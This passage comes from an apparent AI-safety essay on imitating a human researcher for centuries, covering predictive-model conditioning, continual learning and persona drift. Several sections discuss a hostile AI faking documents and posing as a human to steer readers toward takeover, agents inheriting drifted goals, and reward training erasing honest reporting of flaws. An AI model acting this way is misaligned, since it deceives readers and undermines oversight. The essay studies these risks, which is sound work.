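Training a model to do this is difficult. In their method, the learner acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done in its place. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the learner chooses differently from the person recorded, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues describe learning this from recordings alone as an open problem. Neither more data nor a larger model removes the bias. They add that the effect is negligible when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact anyway. That may be true of much of Joe's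 routine work, where he finds out within the hour whether a program runs, but less true of research whose results come years later.

If the same remedy keeps the copy from treating its own acts as evidence of who is acting, the careless researcher's probability stays at 1% forever. The copy then draws 1% of its decisions from him, which comes to 3.5 million in a thousand-year run. Without the remedy, an exact copy has a 1% chance of turning into him completely and a 99% chance of hardly ever acting like him. The laboratory may prefer the steady 1% if he is only a bit sloppy, but it certainly shouldn't if he would leak secrets, because then practically every run would contain a leak.

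### Asking for the year 2050

Wentworth worries about the same kind of inference when a language model is prompted for something he will write in 2050. He thinks the request can fail in two ways. If the model generalises too little, it produces the sort of thing he writes today, so asking for 2050 gains nothing. If it generalises well, it may predict that an AI will have taken over before 2050. The most likely author of a post under Wentworth's name is then that AI, posing as him and presumably trying to influence readers in ways that help it take over. Nobody knows how wide the range of generalisation between these two failures is.

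A prompt can't create the stable environment in which Wentworth would rather simulate researchers, because it only *conditions* the model. It selects, from all the text the model predicts for our world, the text that starts with the prompt. Wentworth wants a *counterfactual*, in which somebody changes one fact about the world and the consequences follow from the change. For example, a falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Wentworth says researchers have had some success with counterfactuals by editing a model's internals, though he doubts the method can yet handle one as complicated as a world without an AI takeover.

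He measures the difficulty in bits, where each bit is a halving of probability. If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, a request for writing from a surviving world has to make up five bits, since 2⁵ = 32. He argues that imitation can safely supply only a few bits. At 20 bits, or about one chance in a million, the surviving worlds are mostly very strange, perhaps because of a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, and few of them contain alignment researchers working as usual. The number of bits depends on the model's estimate of our chances, which may be much more confident than ours.

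One commenter objected that language models already learn from plenty of fiction set in other worlds, so the right prompt should get us text from a safer one. Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all that fiction. A model can learn from it how somebody today imagines a researcher in a safer world, but the laboratory wants what that researcher would actually discover. If AI is going to take over our world, the training data contains nothing from a world where it isn't, so the model has no examples of how such writing differs.

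This seems right about discoveries. A novelist can describe a mathematician who proves a great theorem without supplying the proof. But that doesn't rule out a capable model working out the proof if the prompt called for one, and the commenter thought good enough prompts would get close.

Another commenter suggested specifying a series of reports of ordinary weather that happens to swing several elections towards politicians who regulate AI strictly. Each report would be plausible, so the model wouldn't have to simulate anything extraordinary. He admitted that the model might infer from the pattern that an AI was controlling the weather.

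### When an AI is the likelier author

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues examine this kind of suspicion in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). In their example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by two very strong humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI systems get better at research, exceptionally good research should likewise become more likely to be the work of an AI.

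Asking for something very improbable makes matters worse. A hostile superintelligence could fake almost any document, so a request becomes unsafe when humans are less likely to produce the document than such an AI is to exist. Suppose the model assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance that such an AI already exists and would fake the document in question, and a 1-in-100,000 chance that human researchers would really produce it. Once the document appears in the prompt, the AI is about 100 times as likely to be the author, so the model will predict what that AI would write next. This is dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying his best to say what a hostile superintelligence would say, whose advice they wouldn't trust either.

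There is slight evidence that models react to signs of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI, and the essay ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start, the model gave a human name. It also often rejected newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100, and it didn't flag snow in New York in July as a problem. Their best guess was that models of the time mostly wrote from the standpoint of the present, so the first failure Wentworth describes was more likely than the second. That was over three years ago, and a model with more knowledge of the world should be better at detecting that a document is strange.

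They consider removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model never learns to predict AI authors. But if any gets through, the model may not learn to predict only human authors, and even if none does, a hostile AI could get humans to write what it wants. They also discuss asking only for work that humans could plausibly have done.

One of their warnings applies directly to long runs. A laboratory could have the model predict a year of research, put the result into the next prompt, and ask for another year. But a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the prompt becomes more improbable with every round. Eventually the model will infer that a predictive model produced the text. This is true but doesn't help much, because any continuation is a correct prediction if the model is predicting its own output, and nobody can say which one it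 will produce.

### A notebook five hundred years long

Joe's copy produces the notebook of a 500-year-old one decision at a time, without the laboratory ever asking for it. The mixture argument is somewhat reassuring here, because it shows that an exact predictor that draws every action from its own probabilities doesn't, on average, become more suspicious of its record just because it has acted for a long time.

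But some of what the copy reads comes from outside, such as the clock, incoming messages and the results of its experiments, and this makes the record look less and less like a person's. At 100 times human speed, the copy can write a year of notes between two messages that a colleague sends in the same week. No human record contains anything like this, and no ordinary human keeps a notebook for 500 years. The probability that an ordinary human is writing therefore falls to practically zero, and alternatives that started at one in a billion can become the most probable.

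A copy built on a general language model could explain the notebook in many other ways. The 500-year-olds in its training data are fictional characters, such as vampires, wizards and immortal scientists. If the notebook looks like fiction, the copy may make its author bitter or mad, as novelists tend to make immortals. If it looks like machine output, the copy may do what it expects an AI to do, which could be anything from polite assistance to a takeover. The copy might also correctly infer that it is a program trained to imitate Joe and has been running for 500 years. But there are no examples of how such a program behaves at that age, so the copy would again have to predict its own behavior.

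Wyeth's plan to train the imitator from scratch should help, because a model trained only on recordings of Joe and his surroundings learns to imitate far fewer characters. But it would still learn to imitate Joe in different states. Say he was burnt out for two months during the recording and recovered on a walking holiday. If the copy has a bad week, its notes will look like the start of those two months, and it may continue as Joe did then, but without a holiday to help it recover.

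The laboratory could also disguise the length of the run by changing the dates, deleting old notes, or restarting the copy every simulated morning with only a summary of its work. But the summary would still contain results well ahead of the science the copy learned about in training, and the copy might infer from them that the run has been long.

### How models react to their own mistakes

Nobody has run an imitator of one person for long enough to see whether any of this happens. The closest evidence comes from language models that run for a long time with their own earlier output in their context. Most of these models have had further training to act as helpful assistants, so they are not pure imitators.

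The cleanest experiment is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

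To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was a little lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes, as the careless-researcher example predicts. The effect was no smaller in larger models.

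Models that reason step by step before answering didn't have the problem, perhaps because they recompute the answer instead of continuing the pattern. Some of them could also carry out very long sequences in a single turn, over 2,100 steps for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. This is encouraging, but developers usually teach this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning, and a lab that wants a faithful imitation of Joe may not want to use much of it.

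A long record can also harm some parts of the work more than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models that had to keep a written counter while doing small tasks, with extra blocks of text inserted along the way. The models still did the individual tasks fairly well but lost track of the counter much more often. Joe's copy might likewise still write sensible paragraphs after losing track of which lemmas are proved.

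An agent can also pick up goals from a record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximise profit. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to do something else. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed from it, they often continued in the same direction. A laboratory that upgrades Joe's copy halfway through a run should therefore be careful about giving the old copy's notes to the new one.

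### Staying in character

A chatbot's assistant is a character that a language model has learned to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models each play 275 roles, recorded their internal activity, and found a direction in that activity that separates the usual assistant from the other roles. They then tracked the models' positions along this direction through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects.

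The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. However, a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its own earlier position. This doesn't look like an error that compounds, although the user's latest message was partly a reply to what the model had said.

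These conversations were short. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real programming sessions, including one with 9,643 agent steps. They copied each session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For example, a model that says it has no favourite programming language in a fresh chat might answer "Python" after hours of debugging. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

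In the main test, on the session with 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was usually there at the first checkpoint and didn't keep growing. When the software replaced old parts of a session with a summary, the change neither went away nor got worse on average. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant mostly reversed it.

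If Joe's copy changed like this, the laboratory could detect most of the change within the first few days. But all 23 models continued the same session, which Claude had written, and Ding and colleagues haven't tested how each model drifts over its own work. The size of the change also depended heavily on which AI model did the scoring, and across all 57 sessions, five judges disagreed even about its direction. At one decision per waking minute, the session in the main test would take Joe only ten days, and a thousand-year run is about 36,000 times as long.

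Conversations between copies of the same model may be a better guide to how a copy behaves when it mostly reads its own notes. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate themselves on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The conversations started out alike but diverged, and each model ended in its own style, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend. They mention an extreme case reported by Anthropic, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

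None of these models' habits would have stood out much in a single reply. Joe presumably has tendencies of his own that his colleagues keep in check by changing the subject or telling him he is wrong. A copy of Joe that works alone, or only with other copies, wouldn't have those colleagues.

Agents that run an online shop for months in simulation also change in ways that are harder to explain. In *MerchantBench* (2026), they did far worse than human operators. Some gradually stopped managing the shop and didn't follow up on their earlier decisions. Others stayed busy but lost sight of the goal of ending with as much money as possible, or kept using methods that the results had shown didn't work. An agent that stops managing the shop might be imitating its own recent inactivity, or it might never have learned from experience how to run a shop.

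## Copying a person who keeps learning

A copy of Joe that couldn't learn as he does would fall behind the real Joe, even if it kept his character and never lost track of its notes. At 60, Joe will think with concepts that he lacks at 40, and he will have worked out some of them himself. A model trained on five years of his record copies him as he was in those years, so for a long run it also has to reproduce how he learns.

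*Continual learning* is the lasting acquisition of new concepts and skills while working, and keeping notes is a poor substitute for it. Suppose Joe at 60 could send his notebooks back to himself at 40. The younger Joe would have twenty years of results, but he would need years of study to use most of them, because they rest on ideas he hasn't met. Byrnes, who uses a similar example, remarks that a textbook is more or less a set of such notes, and owning textbooks doesn't make someone a mathematician.

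Byrnes also imagines sealing off a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for the equivalent of 100 years. The phrase is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's, and it refers to a large population of very capable AIs. If these AIs learned as people do, Byrnes would expect them to have developed whole new sciences and schools of philosophy by the end. He wouldn't expect this from language models that can't change their *weights* (the network's parameters), however much text they could process at once. He allows that models might match people if both were sealed off for only a minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

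A commenter objected that people need data too, and that babies sealed in a room would never learn to talk. That is a good reason to give Joe's copy experiments to run and people to write to, but these only help if the copy can learn from them.

### One learner inside another

Byrnes set out his argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* in March 2026. His main example is the Deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. For each action a in situation s, it estimates the total future reward, Q(s, a). After trying the action, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and adjusts its weights to move Q(s, a) closer to

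r + γ × (its highest estimate for any action in s′)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The argument then goes like this:

1. The network starts with random weights and becomes good at the game over millions of such adjustments.
2. A laboratory trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the player's next action throughout this history, from the first clumsy games to the last good ones.
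3. The laboratory freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play by itself, always taking the action it predicts.
4. To carry on as the Deep Q network would have, the transformer has to work out what its teacher would have learned from the latest games. The teacher would have stored those lessons in its weights. The transformer can only use its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes from the text or game record in front of it.
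5. Its activations therefore have to do the work of a different learning algorithm, with its own network and its own rule for changing weights, over millions of steps that build on one another.

Byrnes thinks the last step is impossible in practice. He argues that the only realistic way to find out what millions of steps of a learning algorithm lead to is to run the algorithm and change the weights. But then the system is running the learning algorithm itself and no longer just imitating its results.

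His objection doesn't apply to an ideal imitator. *Solomonoff induction* is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of about 2^(−ℓ). The Deep Q network is one of these programs, so the method's predictions converge to the network's as evidence accumulates. While the method is receiving data from a network of ℓ bits, its total expected error, in the KL measure from the error budget above, stays below about ℓ × ln 2 nats, however long the run lasts. But Solomonoff induction would need unlimited computing power. A transformer chooses only among the rules that its weights can express, and with endless data it converges to whichever of these is closest to the Deep Q network.

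Something like step 5 does happen on a tiny scale. Byrnes cites a 2022 paper in which von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer layer can do the equivalent of one training step on a small regression problem in its input, and that more layers can do more steps. This is *in-context learning*, where a model adapts to its input without changing its weights. But a hundred layers would give about a hundred steps, and the Deep Q network needs millions.

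### A textbook full of unknown words

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which researchers train a language model on text that omits linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, and that adding the working notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject wouldn't help. Nobody had tried this when he proposed it.

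His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. To understand eigenvectors, one first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. A transformer passes each token through its layers in order, and a later layer can't send anything back to an earlier one. The model can use a concept from the start if it is already in the weights. Otherwise, it has to build the whole chain from the textbook within one pass through its layers, and again for the next token. A student who spends a month on the first chapter doesn't have to do this, because their brain has changed by the time they read the second.

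One commenter replied that written reasoning lets a model take more steps in a row than its number of layers would otherwise allow. The model can write down a conclusion from its last layer, read it with its first layer in the next pass, and repeat this thousands of times. The commenter added that the stored activations for earlier text can act much like changed weights. For example, after working out what a matrix is, the model could write a short explanation, and its stored activations for that passage would make the concept available from then on.

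Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains such explanations. Whatever the model writes only makes the textbook longer, and the model still has just one pass to make sense of it before choosing the next token. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the learner that the model imitates has a million 16-bit weights, writing them out once would take about 940,000 tokens, and every training step changes them. The stored activations hold much more than the tokens do, but those from the deep layers are available only to the deep layers of later passes, so the early layers have to start again from the tokens.

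A good imitation doesn't need the exact weights, as long as it behaves the same way. So the dispute is about whether any text could explain eigenvectors, in one pass, to a model that hasn't learned any linear algebra. The commenter still thought this was plausible for models of the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to try several versions, and to detect when one isn't working. He said this would be messy and inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. He admitted that current models are bad at it and that learning to predict text may not be enough to produce the ability. If the ability does require reinforcement learning, it is of little use to a laboratory that wants to copy Joe by imitation alone.

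Another commenter worried that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out models' current performance on programming tasks that take an expert eight hours. Byrnes replied that someone who has read two billion lines of code can do these tasks by combining familiar things in new ways, without any real learning. He may be right, but if every success is explained this way, it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. The linear algebra experiment helps because it fixes in advance what the model doesn't know.

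It also suggests how a test of Joe's copy could mislead. Byrnes expects a language model to be good at imitating Joe as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, because many people have written about the subject. If the laboratory gave the copy a beginner's book on category theory and its answers improved, the model might only be gradually showing knowledge it already had.

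### Choosing a learner from a family

Some of the objections concern transformers more than imitation. A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from each step to the next, so it can perform as many sequential steps as its input has. One commenter noted that reinforcement learning programs apply the same update rule repeatedly, and that a recurrent network might learn the rule from short histories and keep applying it.

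Another commenter had tried this with slot machines. He trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among them over 50 plays, and reported that the network kept learning successfully up to play 100. The rule depends only on how often each machine has been played and how much was won on it. So imitation can sometimes reproduce a way of learning that keeps working beyond the length of the demonstrations, at least when the learner has only a few numbers to track. Byrnes grants that a state of a billion numbers could in principle replace a billion weights. But he doubts that training would ever produce a network that uses such a state correctly, and he expects the result to run many orders of magnitude more slowly than the original learner.

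Wyeth's answer is to build the ability to learn into the system beforehand. He accepts that nobody can imitate a continual learner without already having a very good continual learning algorithm. But engineers could write down a family of such algorithms with adjustable settings. If the family includes Joe's way of learning, training on Joe's record could find the settings that predict him best. During the run, the copy would change its weights, or a very rich set of activations, using a rule selected by imitation training. Wyeth describes this as a system trained only by imitation, which learns because people learn and in the way they learn.

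Byrnes agrees that this works in principle, and their exchange about a thousand-year Joe started from this idea.

The practical difficulties are large, though. Byrnes points out that even ambitious searches over learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits, or 100 yes-or-no decisions, which is tiny compared with the information in an algorithm's source code. Joe's record probably contains enough evidence to settle 100 such decisions, if they affect what he does. Computation is the bigger difficulty, because the laboratory has to run a candidate learner for a long time to see where its rule leads. It also has to estimate everything Joe knew on the first day of the recording. If that estimate makes up for the error in a slightly wrong rule, the learner might match Joe over five years and then diverge from him over fifty.

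The two also discussed a chess version of the question. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose it trains until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and a transformer then learns from the whole history of its improvement. Could the transformer, with frozen weights, keep improving to 3500, far beyond any human? Byrnes felt strongly that it couldn't. Wyeth at first agreed that it certainly couldn't. When he realised that Byrnes also meant future imitation methods, he said it would work, provided the imitator had the same game simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

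Gwern Branwen had suggested that a language model might get better at Go by writing out a position with an estimated value for each move, imagining some continuations, correcting the estimates, and then training on the corrected version. Byrnes had no particular objection, but pointed out that this method keeps changing the model's weights, which he had said an advanced AI would need to do.

### What distilled learners have learned

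*Algorithm distillation* is the most direct attempt so far to copy learning itself. Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They saved the complete training histories of reinforcement learning programs on many small tasks and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Then they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks. In one of their environments, Dark Room, an agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. Each goal position is a separate task.

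The transformer improved from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights, and it needed less experience than the programs it had learned from. This required an input long enough to cover several attempts, usually two to four. A second transformer, trained only on recordings of experts that had already finished learning, mostly failed to improve. A harder version, with a hidden key and a hidden door, had 6,561 possible tasks. The first transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them but did almost as well as possible on the rest.

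A critic soon argued that this shows much less than it seems to. Once an attempt in Dark Room earns a reward, the record shows where the goal is. The transformer only needs the rule "go back to where you were rewarded, and if you haven't been rewarded yet, wander". This would also explain why the transformer trained on experts failed, because experts always find the goal, so their recordings don't show what to do after a failure.

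The slot machine experiment is harder to dismiss. In training, the rewards favoured odd-numbered machines 95% of the time, and in the test they favoured even-numbered ones just as often. The transformer still did nearly as well as the learning rule it had copied, so it must have been responding to what the machines paid. But this rule, too, requires keeping track of only a few numbers.

Byrnes distinguishes learning what a teacher does from learning how the teacher learns. If you watch a friend take an hour to find a monster's weak point in a video game, you may then beat the monster in five minutes, but you haven't learned how to find weak points. To test which kind of learning has happened, he would train the student on histories that stop long before the teacher reaches its best play, then see whether the student gets better than anything it has watched. Laskin and colleagues trained their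 teacher programs until the programs had found the best strategy, so their results can't show which kind of learning happened.

Byrnes says he has found no convincing example in later work either, and he called the whole subfield "a dumpster fire". *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses a type of recurrent network, and he complained that none of the four learning curves in its first figure shows the student outperforming the teacher in its context. A commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample, but withdrew his reading of its main graph when Byrnes pointed out that the student had probably been shown the teacher improving well beyond the point where the graph ends. Neither had the data to check, so the claim remains unproved but has not been shown to be false.

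The experiments still help Joe's laboratory decide what to record. The transformer trained on experts suggests that a copy won't learn how to learn from recordings of Joe doing things he has already mastered. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the choice of histories critical and recommends keeping the moments that show when old information stopped being valid. Joe's laboratory should therefore keep his dead ends and changes of mind, even if they make the record untidy.

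Missing records of a person's learning are hard to replace with artificial ones. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested artificial histories made by adding random errors to an expert's actions. Models trained on them did poorly in unfamiliar environments, apparently because random errors don't resemble the mistakes a learner makes.

Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 learning histories for the small grid worlds, but Joe's five years might include only a few dozen subjects that were new to him. Each history also has to fit into the model's input. If Joe takes three years to master a field, that is about a million waking decisions, or 100 million tokens at 100 tokens per decision. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) calls this dependence on distant history a bottleneck that makes the method hard to extend to complex problems.

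These systems can succeed in ways that make them less faithful copies. When Laskin and colleagues trained a model on only every tenth attempt of a source program, the model learned faster than the program had. A laboratory could presumably leave gaps in Joe's record and hope for a copy that learns faster than Joe. But Joe may notice what is wrong with an idea during his slow weeks, and a copy that skips them could end up with different opinions from his.

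### From the context into the weights

The other approach is to let the copy learn in context for a while and then move what it has learned into its weights. In *context distillation*, developers train a model to answer without a text as it would with the text in its context. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the state of the field, suggests that this and similar methods may be enough, but that something more fundamental may be missing. Language models often learn a new task well in context, but according to the essay there is no universal recipe for carrying that knowledge further. It suggests that the sharp boundary between context and weights may well be part of the problem. In brains, by contrast, changes in the connections between cells last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

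Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, makes the transfer much quicker. A second network reads a document and produces a small set of changes to the language model's weights, so the model doesn't need ordinary training on that document. A commenter cited it as evidence against Byrnes, who thought the idea was cool but didn't count it as real continual learning.

The model would handle the textbook's second chapter better if its weights had already absorbed the first chapter's material on matrices. But the network that produces the weight changes has fixed weights too. It was trained on documents about known subjects, and it may do as badly as the language model on the first page about a new subject. Adding Doc-to-LoRA to the linear algebra experiment could test this.

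Wyeth has become more hopeful about such methods. He used to argue strongly that in-context learning wouldn't be enough, but says this view has made his predictions worse overall. He now leans towards thinking that occasional further training, or training on the model's own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. Byrnes expects that a closed group of language models could not develop useful new concepts and get them into their own weights this way.

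Joe's copy might also forget things as it learns. Neural networks that train on one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones, an effect called *catastrophic interference*. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, large pretrained models suffer from this much less than small ones, but they still suffer from it to some extent. A copy that had studied topology for ten years might be slightly worse at French, which the laboratory could accept. Losing some of Joe's reluctance to cut corners would be more serious, and the loss might not show up until the copy had an opportunity to cut them.

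### New theorems from frozen weights

Language models seem to have reached new mathematical results in 2026. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites recent apparent insights of this kind as a reason to doubt that every goal requires continual learning. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a model, but the model can still discover something.

These results are evidence against the claim that a model with frozen weights can only repeat what people have already written. They also show that written reasoning can achieve a lot when the necessary concepts are already in the weights. Such reasoning could be enough for much of the research a laboratory wants. The commenter who defended written reasoning thinks AI research itself may need little continual learning at present, because there is still so much to do with existing ideas.

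They are weaker evidence about Joe's copy, because these models' training included reinforcement learning, so they aren't pure imitators, and because a proof can be new without requiring a new concept. Byrnes wrote in the discussion of his essay that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. That judgement could go out of date quickly. He would be wrong if a model built a theory on its own new definitions, used that theory to build a second one, and could still work fluently with the second.

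When another commenter pointed to a new system that seemed to make progress much like human mathematicians, Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that mechanically checks whether a proof is valid. People did mathematics for thousands of years without such a program. A checker would help greatly in a long run because it can keep false lemmas out of the copy's notebook. But it can't determine whether a definition is worth having or whether an argument about the safety of an AI system has missed the point, and Joe's copy would have to make such judgments for centuries.

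### Who decides what the copy learns

The laboratory could freeze the copy's weights, but then the copy may be unable to learn what Joe would have learned. If the laboratory instead adds a separate process that changes the weights, the copy is no longer just an imitator, and the argument that imitators are safe because they act like people no longer applies to it.

Byrnes illustrates the second problem with the game Pac-Man. Suppose a program learns from human players who are always kind to the ghosts, and its developers then improve it by reinforcement learning with the score as its reward. It will soon stop being kind to the ghosts, because kindness earns no points. If Joe's copy were rewarded for the number of problems it solved, Joe's habit of telling colleagues about flaws in his own results would earn nothing either.

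The laboratory has roughly these options:

| How the copy learns | What determines the changes | What happens to the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights and a notebook | Only the notebook changes | It applies as well as it did at the start, but the copy may stop understanding its own notes |
| Training on its own notes and conclusions | What the copy wrote earlier | It applies only if Joe would have reached the same conclusions and learned the same lessons from them |
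| Reinforcement learning | A reward | It no longer applies, and the laboratory has to get the reward right |
| A learning rule fitted to Joe's record | An estimate of how Joe learns | It applies if the estimate holds for the whole run |

Training the copy on its own conclusions seems the mildest of the changes because it involves no reward, but the copy would then be imitating itself. Someone could find and delete a false lemma in a notebook, but training on that lemma would make it part of how the copy thinks. How much this matters depends on how often the laboratory trains the copy this way and how well it checks the conclusions first.

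Wyeth's solution, in the last row, would avoid the dilemma if it worked. He argued that it shouldn't take much longer to achieve than other kinds of powerful AI. He mainly fears systems that can cope with unfamiliar situations, and he sees no reason why imitation should come much later than the methods for building those. Byrnes disagreed. If nobody had ever played Go, imitation couldn't produce a Go program, but AlphaZero's method would work just as well. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce dangerous systems before anyone could faithfully imitate a learning human.

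Any copy that really learns is also harder to test. Byrnes notes that nobody can know how good such a system will be at breaking into computers until it has spent a long time studying the subject.

The laboratory could at least measure how long a frozen copy keeps up with Joe. Joe could spend a year on a subject that nobody had written about when the copy's training data ended. The frozen copy would work through the same material with its own notebook, and each month both would get problems that build on what they had covered. If the copy kept pace for three months and then fell behind, runs of up to three months would be reasonable without changing its weights, at least in subjects that are no harder to learn. Larger amounts of work would then require many short runs.

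## What a person would be like after centuries of work

Even if a laboratory solved the learning problem, so that its copy of Joe learned new subjects just as he would, the laboratory still wouldn't know what sort of person the copy should be in year 600. It couldn't work this out from any amount of data on Joe's behaviour.

Two models of Joe could give the same probability to everything he does before he turns 80. After that, model A predicts that he carries on as before, while model B predicts that he gradually stops caring whether his results are true. If the data end at 80, both models predict them equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds between the models don't change. Recording Joe for forty years instead of five wouldn't change them, and neither would adding a thousand other researchers under 80. Records of very old people would extend the data to about age 120, assuming Joe ages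 as they did. If the models differ only after that age, the laboratory has no more reason to prefer A than it had before it collected any data.

Model B looks contrived, and a sensible learner would give it a low starting probability. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about this kind of contrived hypothesis in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

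But models of Joe can disagree about year 600 even if none of them contains an odd clause. If he gets a little more stubborn each decade, a straight line and a curve that flattens out may fit his first eighty years about equally well. The straight line predicts that he eventually becomes impossible to argue with, while the curve predicts that he stays about as stubborn as many 90-year-olds. Even Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor from the previous section, has this problem. Its guarantee limits the total error while data keep arriving, and nobody will ever supply data on Joe at 600.

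Scientists sometimes predict far beyond their observations. Astronomers are confident about what the sun will do in five billion years because they understand the physics and can look at older stars. The laboratory can't look at an older version of Joe, but his brain also obeys physics, so perhaps the laboratory should copy what produces his behaviour instead of the behaviour itself.

### Copying the mechanism

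In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulations from emulations. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as the original system, however it produces them. An *emulation* also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the real memory, or find that there was none.

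Five years of recorded actions contain much more detail than a diary but have the same weakness. Wyeth's plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* adds brain measurements to the record and falls somewhere between cloning and emulation.

The measurements are partly a response to the alien actress, Yudkowsky's image for a predictor that has to be cleverer than the person it predicts. To estimate the probability of Joe's next act given his last ten, one could run many simulated Joes from the same starting point, discard any whose ten acts differ from his, and count what the rest do next. If each act is an equally likely choice between two options, only one simulated Joe in 1,024 matches all ten acts, and about one in a million matches twenty. Brain data that show which way each choice is going would avoid most of the discarded simulations.

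Fresh brain data would make the task too easy. A learner that sees Joe's motor cortex a tenth of a second before he presses a key only has to read off the key, and it learns nothing about why he chose it. Wyeth would make the data older as training goes on, so that the learner has to work out what happens in Joe's head over one second, and eventually over an hour. The easiest way to do that for a whole hour may be to simulate him.

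This is only a sketch of a method, and it has an obvious limit for very long runs. Five years contain about 44,000 hours but only 60 months, so the learner would get plenty of practice at imitating Joe over an hour, hardly any over a year, and none over a decade.

During longer gaps, more outside influences also reach Joe, such as a phone call from his sister. To screen these off, as Wyeth requires, the laboratory would have to record practically everything that reaches Joe's senses. Wyeth expects this to take a very carefully constructed environment, and he isn't sure how difficult that is in practice. Even if it works, the more the laboratory controls Joe's surroundings, the less it learns about how he acts elsewhere.

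The brain measurements are poor. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scanners and scalp electrodes can follow the whole brain but can't pick out single neurons. Surgeons who insert fine silicon probes during an operation can record up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain. It can stay in place while people go about their day, and its first three users, all with quadriplegia, have used it for more than 4,900 hours. Joe is healthy and might reasonably refuse an implant.

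A start-up called Exin has tried something similar with a single mouse. According to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, a Chinese news report, the company connected an AI agent to the mouse for three nights. The agent received brain and muscle signals, movement data and video. It chose what to show or play to the mouse, predicted the reaction, compared the prediction with what the mouse did, and corrected its model. On the third night it ran 2,185 such trials. Exin's chief executive says the predictions improved every night, but that individual responses and new kinds of stimulus are still very hard to predict. All of this is the company's own account and has not been peer reviewed.

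### Flies, and a cubic millimetre of cortex

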